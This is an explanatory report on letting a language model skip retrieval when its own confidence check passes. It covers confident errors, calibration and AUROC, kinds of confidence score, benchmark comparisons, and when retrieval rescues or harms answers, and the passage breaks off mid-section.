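# When a language model checks its own answer and skips retrieval: compute saved and factual errors let through

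## What does it mean for a model to check its own answer and skip retrieval?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or reply to the text it receives. Many people now ask such models factual questions, and a model can answer in two ways. It can give a closed-book answer, which relies only on what it learned in training. Or the system around the model can first look up documents, in a fixed collection or on the web, and pass them to the model with the question. This lookup is retrieval, and engineers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction between models that rely on their parameters (the numbers set by training) and models that can use a search engine or another tool.

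Closed-book answers are quick, but some are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

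Part of the explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks score that answer and a wrong guess as zero, so guessing can only raise the model's score.

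*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how much current models can answer from memory, using 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. The models get no documents or tools and are told to abstain unless they are confident. In November 2025 the best models answered 39% correctly. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' harder revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Everyday questions are easier, so a good model can presumably answer a larger share of them unaided.

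Retrieval helps with the rest, but it doesn't prevent every error. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations on legal, research, medical and coding matters, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and still above 30% with it. Each retrieval also requires the system to run a search and the model to process the results while the user waits. That work is unnecessary when the model can answer correctly without it, as with a question about the capital of France.

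### The self-check and the exit

Intrinsic verification with early exit is meant to use retrieval only where it is needed. The model first writes a closed-book answer, then scores that answer without looking anything up, a step called self-check or intrinsic verification. The score can be based on, for example, a number the model writes or the agreement among repeated answers. A simple rule, the gate, compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the system returns the closed-book answer unchanged, which is the early exit. Otherwise, the system retrieves.

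In a retrieval pipeline, early exit means skipping the lookup. Computer scientists also use the term when a network stops partway through its layers, as in *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) and *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026), and when a reasoning model cuts its written working short, as *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Skipping a lookup involves neither of these.

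Yona and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty matters more when it has access to tools, because something has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. Without such a signal, a system must rely on crude rules about the type of question. The gate is about the simplest way to use one, with a single score and a single cut-off.

### A pipeline with an exit, step by step

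A tiered pipeline from March 2026 shows the design in full. It has four phases, and the self-check is the first.

The model drafts an answer. The system splits the draft into atomic claims, single statements that are each true or false on their own. It checks these claims against the constraints in the question, such as a date range or a requested quantity, and scores them. If the score reaches the threshold (70 in the designers' example), the system sends the draft to the user and skips the remaining phases.

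Otherwise, the system begins a search. In the second phase, a domain detector identifies the question's subject and directs the search to trusted sources on that subject, with the open web as a fallback. In the third phase, a filter removes irrelevant passages. In the fourth phase, the model writes a new answer from the remaining passages, and the system checks each claim against them. If the system cannot confirm a factual basis for the answer, it declines to answer.

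The first and last phases both check claims, but the last phase compares each claim with a document that somebody else wrote, while the first uses only the question and the model's own memory. One of the test sets, for example, includes questions about who held a certain post between two given dates. Suppose the model names a person and adds that she held the post from 2003 to 2007. The self-check can establish that the answer names a person and that the stated years cover the period in the question. But the years came from the same memory as the name, so if both are wrong but consistent with each other, nothing in the first phase will catch the error.

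The designers tested the pipeline on 650 questions from five benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A judge model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared the pipeline's answer to each question with the answer Llama gave without the pipeline. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge preferred the pipeline's answer.

| Benchmark | Typical question | Questions compared | Pipeline preferred | Tie | Plain model preferred | Win rate |
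|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA v2 | Who held a post in a given period | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 | 83.7% |
| MMLU Global Facts | Exact world statistics | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 | 78.0% |
| FreshQA v2 | Current events, some with false premises | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 | 64.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Popular myths | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 | 54.7% |
| HaluEval General | General knowledge, science, coding | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 50.0% |

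The TimeQA win rate, the highest in the table, needs caution because it covers only 86 questions. The designers started with 150, but their search service quota ran out and 64 runs produced no answer. It is still plausible that retrieval helps most when a question asks for a narrow date or an exact figure that a small model is unlikely to have stored, and least when the answer is common knowledge.

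The plain model won 65 comparisons. The designers attributed about 30 of those to questions it could already answer from memory as well as it could with the web, so searching added work without improving accuracy. This is the best argument in these results for letting a model skip retrieval. Searching also sometimes made answers worse. One question wrongly assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, and the pipeline found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed the second title.

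On HaluEval, the gate exited on 30 of the 150 questions (20%). The designers describe these exits as correct and say they fell on procedural and creative tasks, where there may be little to look up. But they give no accuracy figure for the exited answers, and neither of their main measures can substitute for one.

The win rate cannot show whether an exited answer is false, because an exited answer is the model's own closed-book answer. The judge is then comparing two answers from the same memory and will tend to call a tie, as the designers point out. Two answers with the same mistake also tie. The hallucination rate cannot show it either, because it is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved documents don't support, and an exited answer has no retrieved documents. The 20% therefore measures how much searching the gate avoided on that benchmark, and it is unknown how many of the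 30 answers were false.

### Four things that can happen at the gate

The table below shows what the test leaves out, using invented counts for 1,000 questions. Each closed-book answer is right or wrong, and the gate either lets it exit or sends the question to retrieval.

| | Exits | Goes on to retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer right | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Closed-book answer wrong | 50 | 350 | 400 |
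| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The skip rate is the share of all questions on which the gate exits, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The compute saved depends on this rate, which a system can calculate without knowing whether any of its answers are true.

The 50 wrong answers that skip retrieval are confident errors, meaning that each scored above the threshold in the self-check. They reach the user with no outside check. Yona and colleagues use the phrase slightly differently, for a falsehood that the model delivers without suitable hedging. An error can fit either definition without the other, as when a hesitantly worded answer scores well in the self-check.

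The accepted error rate is the share of returned answers that are wrong. For the exits alone it is 50 out of 500, or 10%. The rate for the whole system also depends on what retrieval does with the other 500 questions. Suppose retrieval corrects 240 of the 350 wrong answers, leaves 50 wrong and leads the system to decline the other 60. Suppose it also makes 10 of the 150 right answers wrong by finding misleading text. The system then returns 940 answers, of which 110 are wrong, so its accepted error rate is about 12%. The rescue rate, which is the share of all questions where retrieval turned a wrong answer right, is 24%, and the harm rate, where it turned a right answer wrong, is 1%.

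Of those 110 wrong answers, 50 were ones the model accepted without retrieval. Even perfect retrieval would not fix them, because the system never ran a search. A stricter threshold for skipping retrieval would remove some of these errors, but it would also trigger unnecessary searches for more of the 450 correct answers.

Published error rates may use a different denominator, which can change the figure substantially. In AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including abstentions. At the test's launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lower rates, and an accuracy of 16%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like this could suit systems that route questions to outside tools, because it so often abstains when it lacks the answer.

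The model failed to give a correct answer on 84% of the questions, and 26% of those failures were wrong answers. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all the questions and right on 16%. A gate that retrieved whenever the model abstained and skipped retrieval whenever it answered would have let through more wrong answers than right ones. The questions are deliberately hard and the test was not designed as a gate, so these numbers do not carry over to ordinary use. They show that a model can abstain often and still be a poor judge of the answers it chooses to give.

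### Calibration and ranking

Everything at the gate depends on the score, and a score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of the answers with a score of 80 are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

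Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is how consistently right answers score higher than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

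In this example, a model gives five answers, three right and two wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. Three different self-checks each score the same five answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60 | 99 | 95 |
| 2 | Right | 60 | 98 | 85 |
| 3 | Right | 60 | 97 | 60 |
| 4 | Wrong | 60 | 96 | 80 |
| 5 | Wrong | 60 | 95 | 40 |
| Average score | | 60 | 97 | 72 |
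| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

Check A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer a score of 60, and 60% of the answers are right. But it can't help decide which answers should skip retrieval, because any threshold treats them all alike. At a threshold of 60 they all skip retrieval, and at 70 none do. Yona and colleagues use the same constant score of 0.6 to make this point.

Check B is badly overconfident. Its scores average 97, but only 60% of the answers are right. A threshold of 70 lets all five answers through, including the two wrong ones. But Check B scores every right answer higher than both wrong ones, so raising the threshold to 97 would let the three right answers through and hold back the two wrong ones.

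Check C is closer to what real systems produce. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. At a threshold of 70, answers 1, 2 and 4 exit, so the skip rate is 60%, and one of the three exits is a confident error. Raising the threshold to 85 removes the error but lowers the skip rate to 40%.

A gate uses only the order of the scores and the position of the threshold. Rescaling every score without changing the order, and moving the threshold to match, lets the same answers skip retrieval, so this kind of recalibration cannot remove a confident error by itself. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for a similar reason, since reported confidence is often on the wrong scale even where its order is informative.

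Calibration is still useful because it lets a designer estimate the maximum error rate from the threshold. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 70 means that at most about 30% of the exits are wrong. With Check B, 40% are wrong at the same threshold, and the designer would discover this only by testing against known answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses an example with two answers to argue for reporting both ranking and calibration. That seems right for a gate, because ranking determines which combinations of skip rate and error rate are possible, and calibration helps a designer find the wanted one.

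Good ranking, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, is rarer than good calibration. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values, which measure ranking, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The share of right answers withheld fell below 5% only once AUROC reached 0.95, well above anything they found for questions of this kind.

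A system that can only answer or refuse loses those right answers. A gate sends the questions to retrieval instead, and most should still be answered correctly, but the system skips retrieval less often. At an AUROC of 0.71, a designer who wanted that level of safety would have to run a lookup on more than half of the questions that the model had already answered correctly.

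## Can a model tell when its own answer is right?

A model can tell to some extent when its own answer is right. On short factual questions, most self-checks rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would, but many wrong answers still get high scores. How well a self-check ranks answers depends on the kind of score, the model and the questions. Some scores need no computation beyond producing the answer, while others require the model to answer the same question ten more times.

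### Six kinds of score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a user asks who wrote the novel *Middlemarch* and the model replies "George Eliot", which is right. It gave "George" a probability of 0.60 and then "Eliot" a probability of 0.90. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

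Multiplying the two gives 0.54, the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so designers usually average the logarithms instead:

average log-probability = (1/N) × Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the answer. Here the average is (ln 0.60 + ln 0.90)/2 = −0.31, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.73. This score requires no extra model call, but it requires the token probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

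A second family uses only the first token of the answer, because that token often settles which person or place the model will name. Suppose the alternatives to "George" were "Mary" at 0.20, "Jane" at 0.15 and "Charlotte" at 0.05. The margin is the gap between the top two, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probability is spread, and here it is 1.06. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, turn entropy into a confidence score using the K = 100 likeliest first tokens:

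first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

If the other 96 tokens have almost no probability, this gives 1 − 1.06/4.61 = 0.77.

The system can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" as a share of the total it gives to both options. If "true" gets 0.72 and "false" gets 0.18, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This method requires one short extra call and access to the token probabilities.

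Stated confidence is a number, such as 95%, that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It works with any model that returns text, and the model can give the number in the same reply as the answer or in a short second call.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the one returned. The system asks the question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. Five samples might be "George Eliot" three times, "Mary Ann Evans" once and "Jane Austen" once. An exact comparison of the wording gives an agreement of 3/5. But Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name, so a comparison of meanings gives 4/5. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to these groups of meanings:

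semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group) × log(share of group)

When four of five sampled answers agree, their entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed, so a gate skips retrieval when the entropy is low. Sampling the answers takes five extra calls, and another model usually has to group the ones that agree.

Finally, a probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute as they process text. The usual form is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 1.1, the score p is 0.75. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, but running it afterward takes almost no compute.

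| Score | Access needed | Extra model calls | Value for "George Eliot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | None | −0.31 |
| First-token margin | Token probabilities | None | 0.40 |
| First-token confidence | Token probabilities | None | 0.77 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None or one short call | 0.95 |
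| Agreement in meaning | Text only | Five, plus grouping | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Five, plus grouping | 0.50 |
| Probe | Hidden states, labelled examples | None | 0.75 |

These values are on different scales, so each score needs its own threshold. The calculations don't use the fact that Eliot wrote the book.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. They drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 48% of the time, while the average agreement among its answers was about 84%. They also found that measured agreement is too high when the same samples are used both to select the most common answer and to score it, because that answer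 may lead partly by chance. Scoring it on a separate batch of samples removes this bias.

### The early evidence and its limits

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding twenty examples largely fixed the calibration. On short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap was wider in larger models.

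Models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging options written by people, probably because a model only produces answers it already rates as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the training signal. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, but much of this ability didn't carry over to a story-completion test, where the AUROC was only 0.61. It rose to 0.85 once the training included that kind of task.

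Most of those tests used models that had only learned to continue text. Later studies of chat models give mixed results. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) improved the ranking for some models, but for Gemini its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance, compared with 0.81 for the model's stated confidence. A model's reply about whether it knows something is also generated text, and it can contradict the model's answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal when asked directly, but claimed not to know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer.

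Stated confidence may have a similar weakness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kumaran from the same year, which found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit or withhold an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### Thirty-five methods on six datasets

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for retrieval. They tested eight published systems that decide when to retrieve and 27 general uncertainty scores, all with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The retriever searched Wikipedia by keyword. For each uncertainty score, they trained a classifier on separate questions to decide when to retrieve. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

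The table's fourth column shows accuracy with the uncertainty score that did best on each dataset, and the fifth shows how often the gate using that score skipped retrieval. The last column shows the highest AUROC among the five scores examined most closely, which may come from a different score.

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty gate | Skip rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
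| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 19% | 0.63 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 4% | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 72% | 0.74 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 2% | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 1% | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 1% | 0.67 |

The gate beat constant retrieval on all six datasets, but usually by less than two points. It skipped most lookups only on TriviaQA. On that dataset, the model could already answer almost two thirds of the questions, and retrieving for every question lowered accuracy. Questions in the last three datasets require combining several facts. The model rarely answered those correctly from memory, so the gate used retrieval for nearly all of them.

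The more elaborate systems were often poor at detecting what the model knew. DRAGIN, which uses token probabilities as the model writes, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, 66.6%, but the AUROC of its retrieval signal was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Rowen compares answers across languages and models, with about 29 to 80 model calls per question, and its AUROC never rose above 0.51. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, reached 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Evidently, a system can answer well by searching a lot, even if its self-check is useless.

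Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the uncertainty gates used at most two model calls per question. This figure looks too low for the scores that rely on sampling, because it equals one call plus the retrieval rate and so seems to omit the samples.

They also trained each gate on one dataset and tested it on another. Final accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the gates became noticeably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer, and they retrieved more often. These results all come from one small model. In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) found a similar benefit with another small model, Llama 2 7B. On Natural Questions, a gate using semantic entropy beat both always retrieving and never retrieving.

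Sampling several answers may not be worth the extra compute for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Gabriel and Wang tested three such models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning across ten samples and 0.70 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six tests, but agreement required generating eleven answers instead of one. Combining the two added only about 0.02. First-token confidence seems the sensible method to try first for short answers from an open model.

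### What hidden states add

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, studied how well a model can do the broader task of judging any short factual claim, whoever wrote it, from the claim alone. They compared 18 methods using three small models and nine datasets, one of which covered 25 languages. The claims came from templates, human fact-checking and long passages written by models. They left out sampling methods, which need the original question.

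Their own method, INTRA, had the highest average score. For each layer of the model, it takes a weighted average of the hidden states of the claim's tokens, with learned weights that favour the more informative ones. A linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true. INTRA then rescales the probabilities from the middle third of the layers and adds them up with a second set of learned weights:

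INTRA = Σ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

Here pₗ is the probability from layer l, q is the rescaling, and βₗ and b are learned. The team trained it only on claims made from PopQA questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine datasets for INTRA and some of the alternatives.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
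| Stated score | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Probability of the whole claim | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Average token entropy | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Stated score with web search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

With Llama, INTRA matched the version with web search in about a twentieth of the computing time. With the other two models, the search version scored 5 to 7 points higher. The search version was also fairly basic, since the same small model judged each claim from five search snippets. The tie on Llama is therefore weak evidence that hidden states could replace a good retrieval system.

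INTRA was weakest on Phi-4-mini, where two simpler probes did better, with an AUROC of about 0.73. The best method varied across the five languages with enough claims to analyse, and its AUROC ranged from 0.59 in Portuguese to 0.71 in Romanian. When asked to state a score outside English, the model refused or gave no usable score in up to 58% of cases. Plain token probabilities failed on the least-known people and places, but INTRA still did best there. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.84 without any search, so a good part of the shortfall probably comes from how little the small models know.

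These results apply only loosely to a gate, which has to evaluate the model's own answers, because Llama generated the claims in only two of the nine datasets.

Xi and colleagues tested probes on a model's own answers. They used two reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and read the hidden state just before the final answer began. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. On Natural Questions, which the probe had not trained on, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.01. For the smaller Ministral model on SimpleQA, where only 6% of answers were right, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

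The probe was much better at telling which questions the model could answer than at picking the right one from several answers to the same question, where its AUROC was about 0.65. This weakness matters less for a gate, which mostly compares different questions. But on multiple-choice questions where Qwen chose the same wrong option however the options were ordered, the probe's average score was still 0.67. None of the scores tested, including the probe's, detected these confident errors.

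Outsiders can't read a closed model's hidden states, but its developer could train it to output confidence scores based on them. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence numbers in Qwen's own reasoning with the probe's scores and trained a model on the edited text. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.78 on the three datasets not used in training.

A model's hidden states also hold some information about whether its answer will be right before it answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested probes on the hidden states of five open models. On factual questions, the probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, by 0.11 AUROC before answering and by 0.10 afterwards. A gate that used the earlier score could send a question straight to retrieval and save the compute needed to draft an answer.

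### Newer models, and reasoning before answering

Most of the experiments above used small open models. With the leading commercial models, researchers usually have to rely on stated confidence and agreement, and stated confidence may now predict correctness better than agreement does. In one set of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for agreement across ten samples. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement was slightly better. In two other sets of tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was lower, between 0.66 and 0.75 for the newer models. The paper covers reasoning and agent tasks, so the results may differ for plain factual recall.

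A high average can also hide confidence scores so close together that a designer has almost no choice of threshold. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% confidence band. In one condition, 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely.

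One might expect a model to judge itself better after thinking a question through. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they started on a question, and again after they had reasoned and answered. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
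| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The gains on TriviaQA were small, and the margins of error overlap. The only large improvement was Claude's on mathematics, and Claude got worse on logic puzzles. The design doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of having an answer to look at. The question also changes, according to *CALIBER* (2026), because confidence before answering estimates whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether that particular answer is right.

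*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 at three reasoning effort settings using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so raising effort above standard did not improve the score.

The evidence that reasoning helps is better in mathematics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a probe worked much better on a model trained to reason at length than on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B. Working through a calculation can expose a mistake in it, but thinking longer about a fact the model never learned gives it nothing new to check against.

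Reasoning can make even the scores that take the least compute less reliable. When Xi and colleagues averaged the probabilities of Qwen's answer tokens, the AUROC was 0.64 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for stated confidence. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer in its working before it writes it out, so the answer tokens probably get high probabilities whether or not they are right. The good results for first-token confidence came from models that answered directly, and may not hold for reasoning models.

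### From AUROC to wrong answers

How many errors a gate lets through depends on AUROC, how often the model is right, and how the scores are distributed. For simplicity, the next table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with right answers scoring higher on average. It gives the share of wrong answers among the top-scored 40% of questions, which is the accepted error rate at a skip rate of 40%.

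| AUROC | Model right on 30% | Model right on 60% | Model right on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If a model is right on 60% of 1,000 questions and its self-check has an AUROC of 0.7, a gate that skips retrieval on 400 of them would let through about 94 wrong answers. Choosing 400 at random would let through 160, so the self-check removes around two fifths of the errors. Of the five scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined closely, the best on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.74, with a model that was right 64% of the time. With that score, about 18% of the answers given without retrieval would be wrong.

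Results with real scores may be worse than this, because models often give top scores to many wrong answers, whereas a bell curve assumes that few wrong answers score that high.

A gate with a higher AUROC can still let through a larger share of wrong answers on a different set of questions. Gabriel and Wang measured an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.89 on PopQA for Llama 3.1 8B's first-token confidence. But the model answered 64% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and only 27% of the PopQA ones. The same calculation gives about 13% wrong exits on TriviaQA and 43% on PopQA. Even a perfect self-check that exited on 400 of 1,000 PopQA questions would let through 130 wrong answers, because the model would get only 270 right.

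## Does confidence show which questions retrieval would help?

Confidence only partly shows which questions retrieval would help. A self-check estimates whether the model's closed-book answer is right, but the value of a lookup depends on whether it would correct that answer, leave it unchanged, or make it wrong.

### Four outcomes of a lookup

Suppose a system answers every question twice, once closed-book and once after retrieval, and somebody marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then falls into one of four cells.

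| | Right after retrieval | Wrong after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer right | No change | Harm |
| Closed-book answer wrong | Rescue | No change |

A perfect self-check would identify the row but give no information about the column.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) fills in a table like this for 25,870 questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a closed-book draft, a retriever found five Wikipedia passages, and the model then revised its draft using them. One draft credited the song *Going to Kansas City* to Charlie Christian, and after reading the passages the model corrected this to the real writers, Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller. Another draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched its answer to her.

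Across three retrieval methods, revision changed 9% to 13% of all answers from wrong to right and about 3% from right to wrong. About 53% of the drafts were wrong, so roughly three quarters or more of those stayed wrong. The prompt told the model to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported another answer. A neutral prompt led to more changes in both directions.

Average accuracy doesn't show how many answers retrieval corrects and how many it makes wrong. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compare a system where retrieval corrects 3% of answers and makes none wrong with one where it corrects 13% and makes 10% wrong. Both gain three percentage points, but only the second would benefit from choosing more carefully when to use the documents.

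Designers of model cascades, in which a small model passes some questions to a larger one, face the same problem. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note that using the first model's confidence to decide which questions to pass on often works well, even though it ignores the second model's mistakes. It works less well when the second model is a specialist that handles only some inputs. Retrieval is arguably like such a specialist, because it can only help with what the collection contains. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that passing on the questions the first model probably got wrong is the correct rule only if the second model never errs.

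### What the gate has to predict

Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, give an exact formula for what a gate adds. Let D be the gain from retrieval on a question: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 for no change. Let R be 1 if the gate retrieves and 0 if it exits. The gain only counts where the gate retrieves, so

accuracy with the gate = closed-book accuracy + mean(R × D)

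A random gate with the same skip rate picks its questions without regard to D. On average it collects a proportional share of the total gain:

accuracy with a random gate = closed-book accuracy + mean(R) × mean(D)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

advantage of the gate = mean(R × D) − mean(R) × mean(D) = Cov(R, D)

This is the covariance of R and D, which measures how much they rise and fall together. A gate beats a random one exactly to the extent that it retrieves for questions with above-average gain.

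In the invented example of 1,000 questions from the start of the report, the gate retrieved for 500 questions. Retrieval rescued 240 of those answers and harmed 10, a net gain of 230 right answers. Suppose that retrieval would have rescued 20 of the other 500 answers and harmed 30. Retrieving for all 1,000 questions would then gain 220 right answers, and retrieving for a random half would gain 110 on average. The gate therefore gains 120 more right answers than the random gate, or 12 percentage points, which matches the formula: 0.230 − 0.5 × 0.220 = 0.120.

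The formula does not include the self-check's AUROC. If the collection contained none of the facts the model lacked, a gate with a perfect AUROC could send every wrong answer to retrieval and correct none of them. The formula does not include calibration either, and recalibrating the scores changed none of the decisions that Dong and colleagues checked.

### How much a perfect choice could add

The second result sets a ceiling. Imagine a gate that knows both outcomes in advance and can retrieve as often as it likes. It gets a question right whenever at least one of the two answers is right. Those questions are the ones the model gets right from memory plus the rescues. They are also the ones it gets right after retrieval plus the harms:

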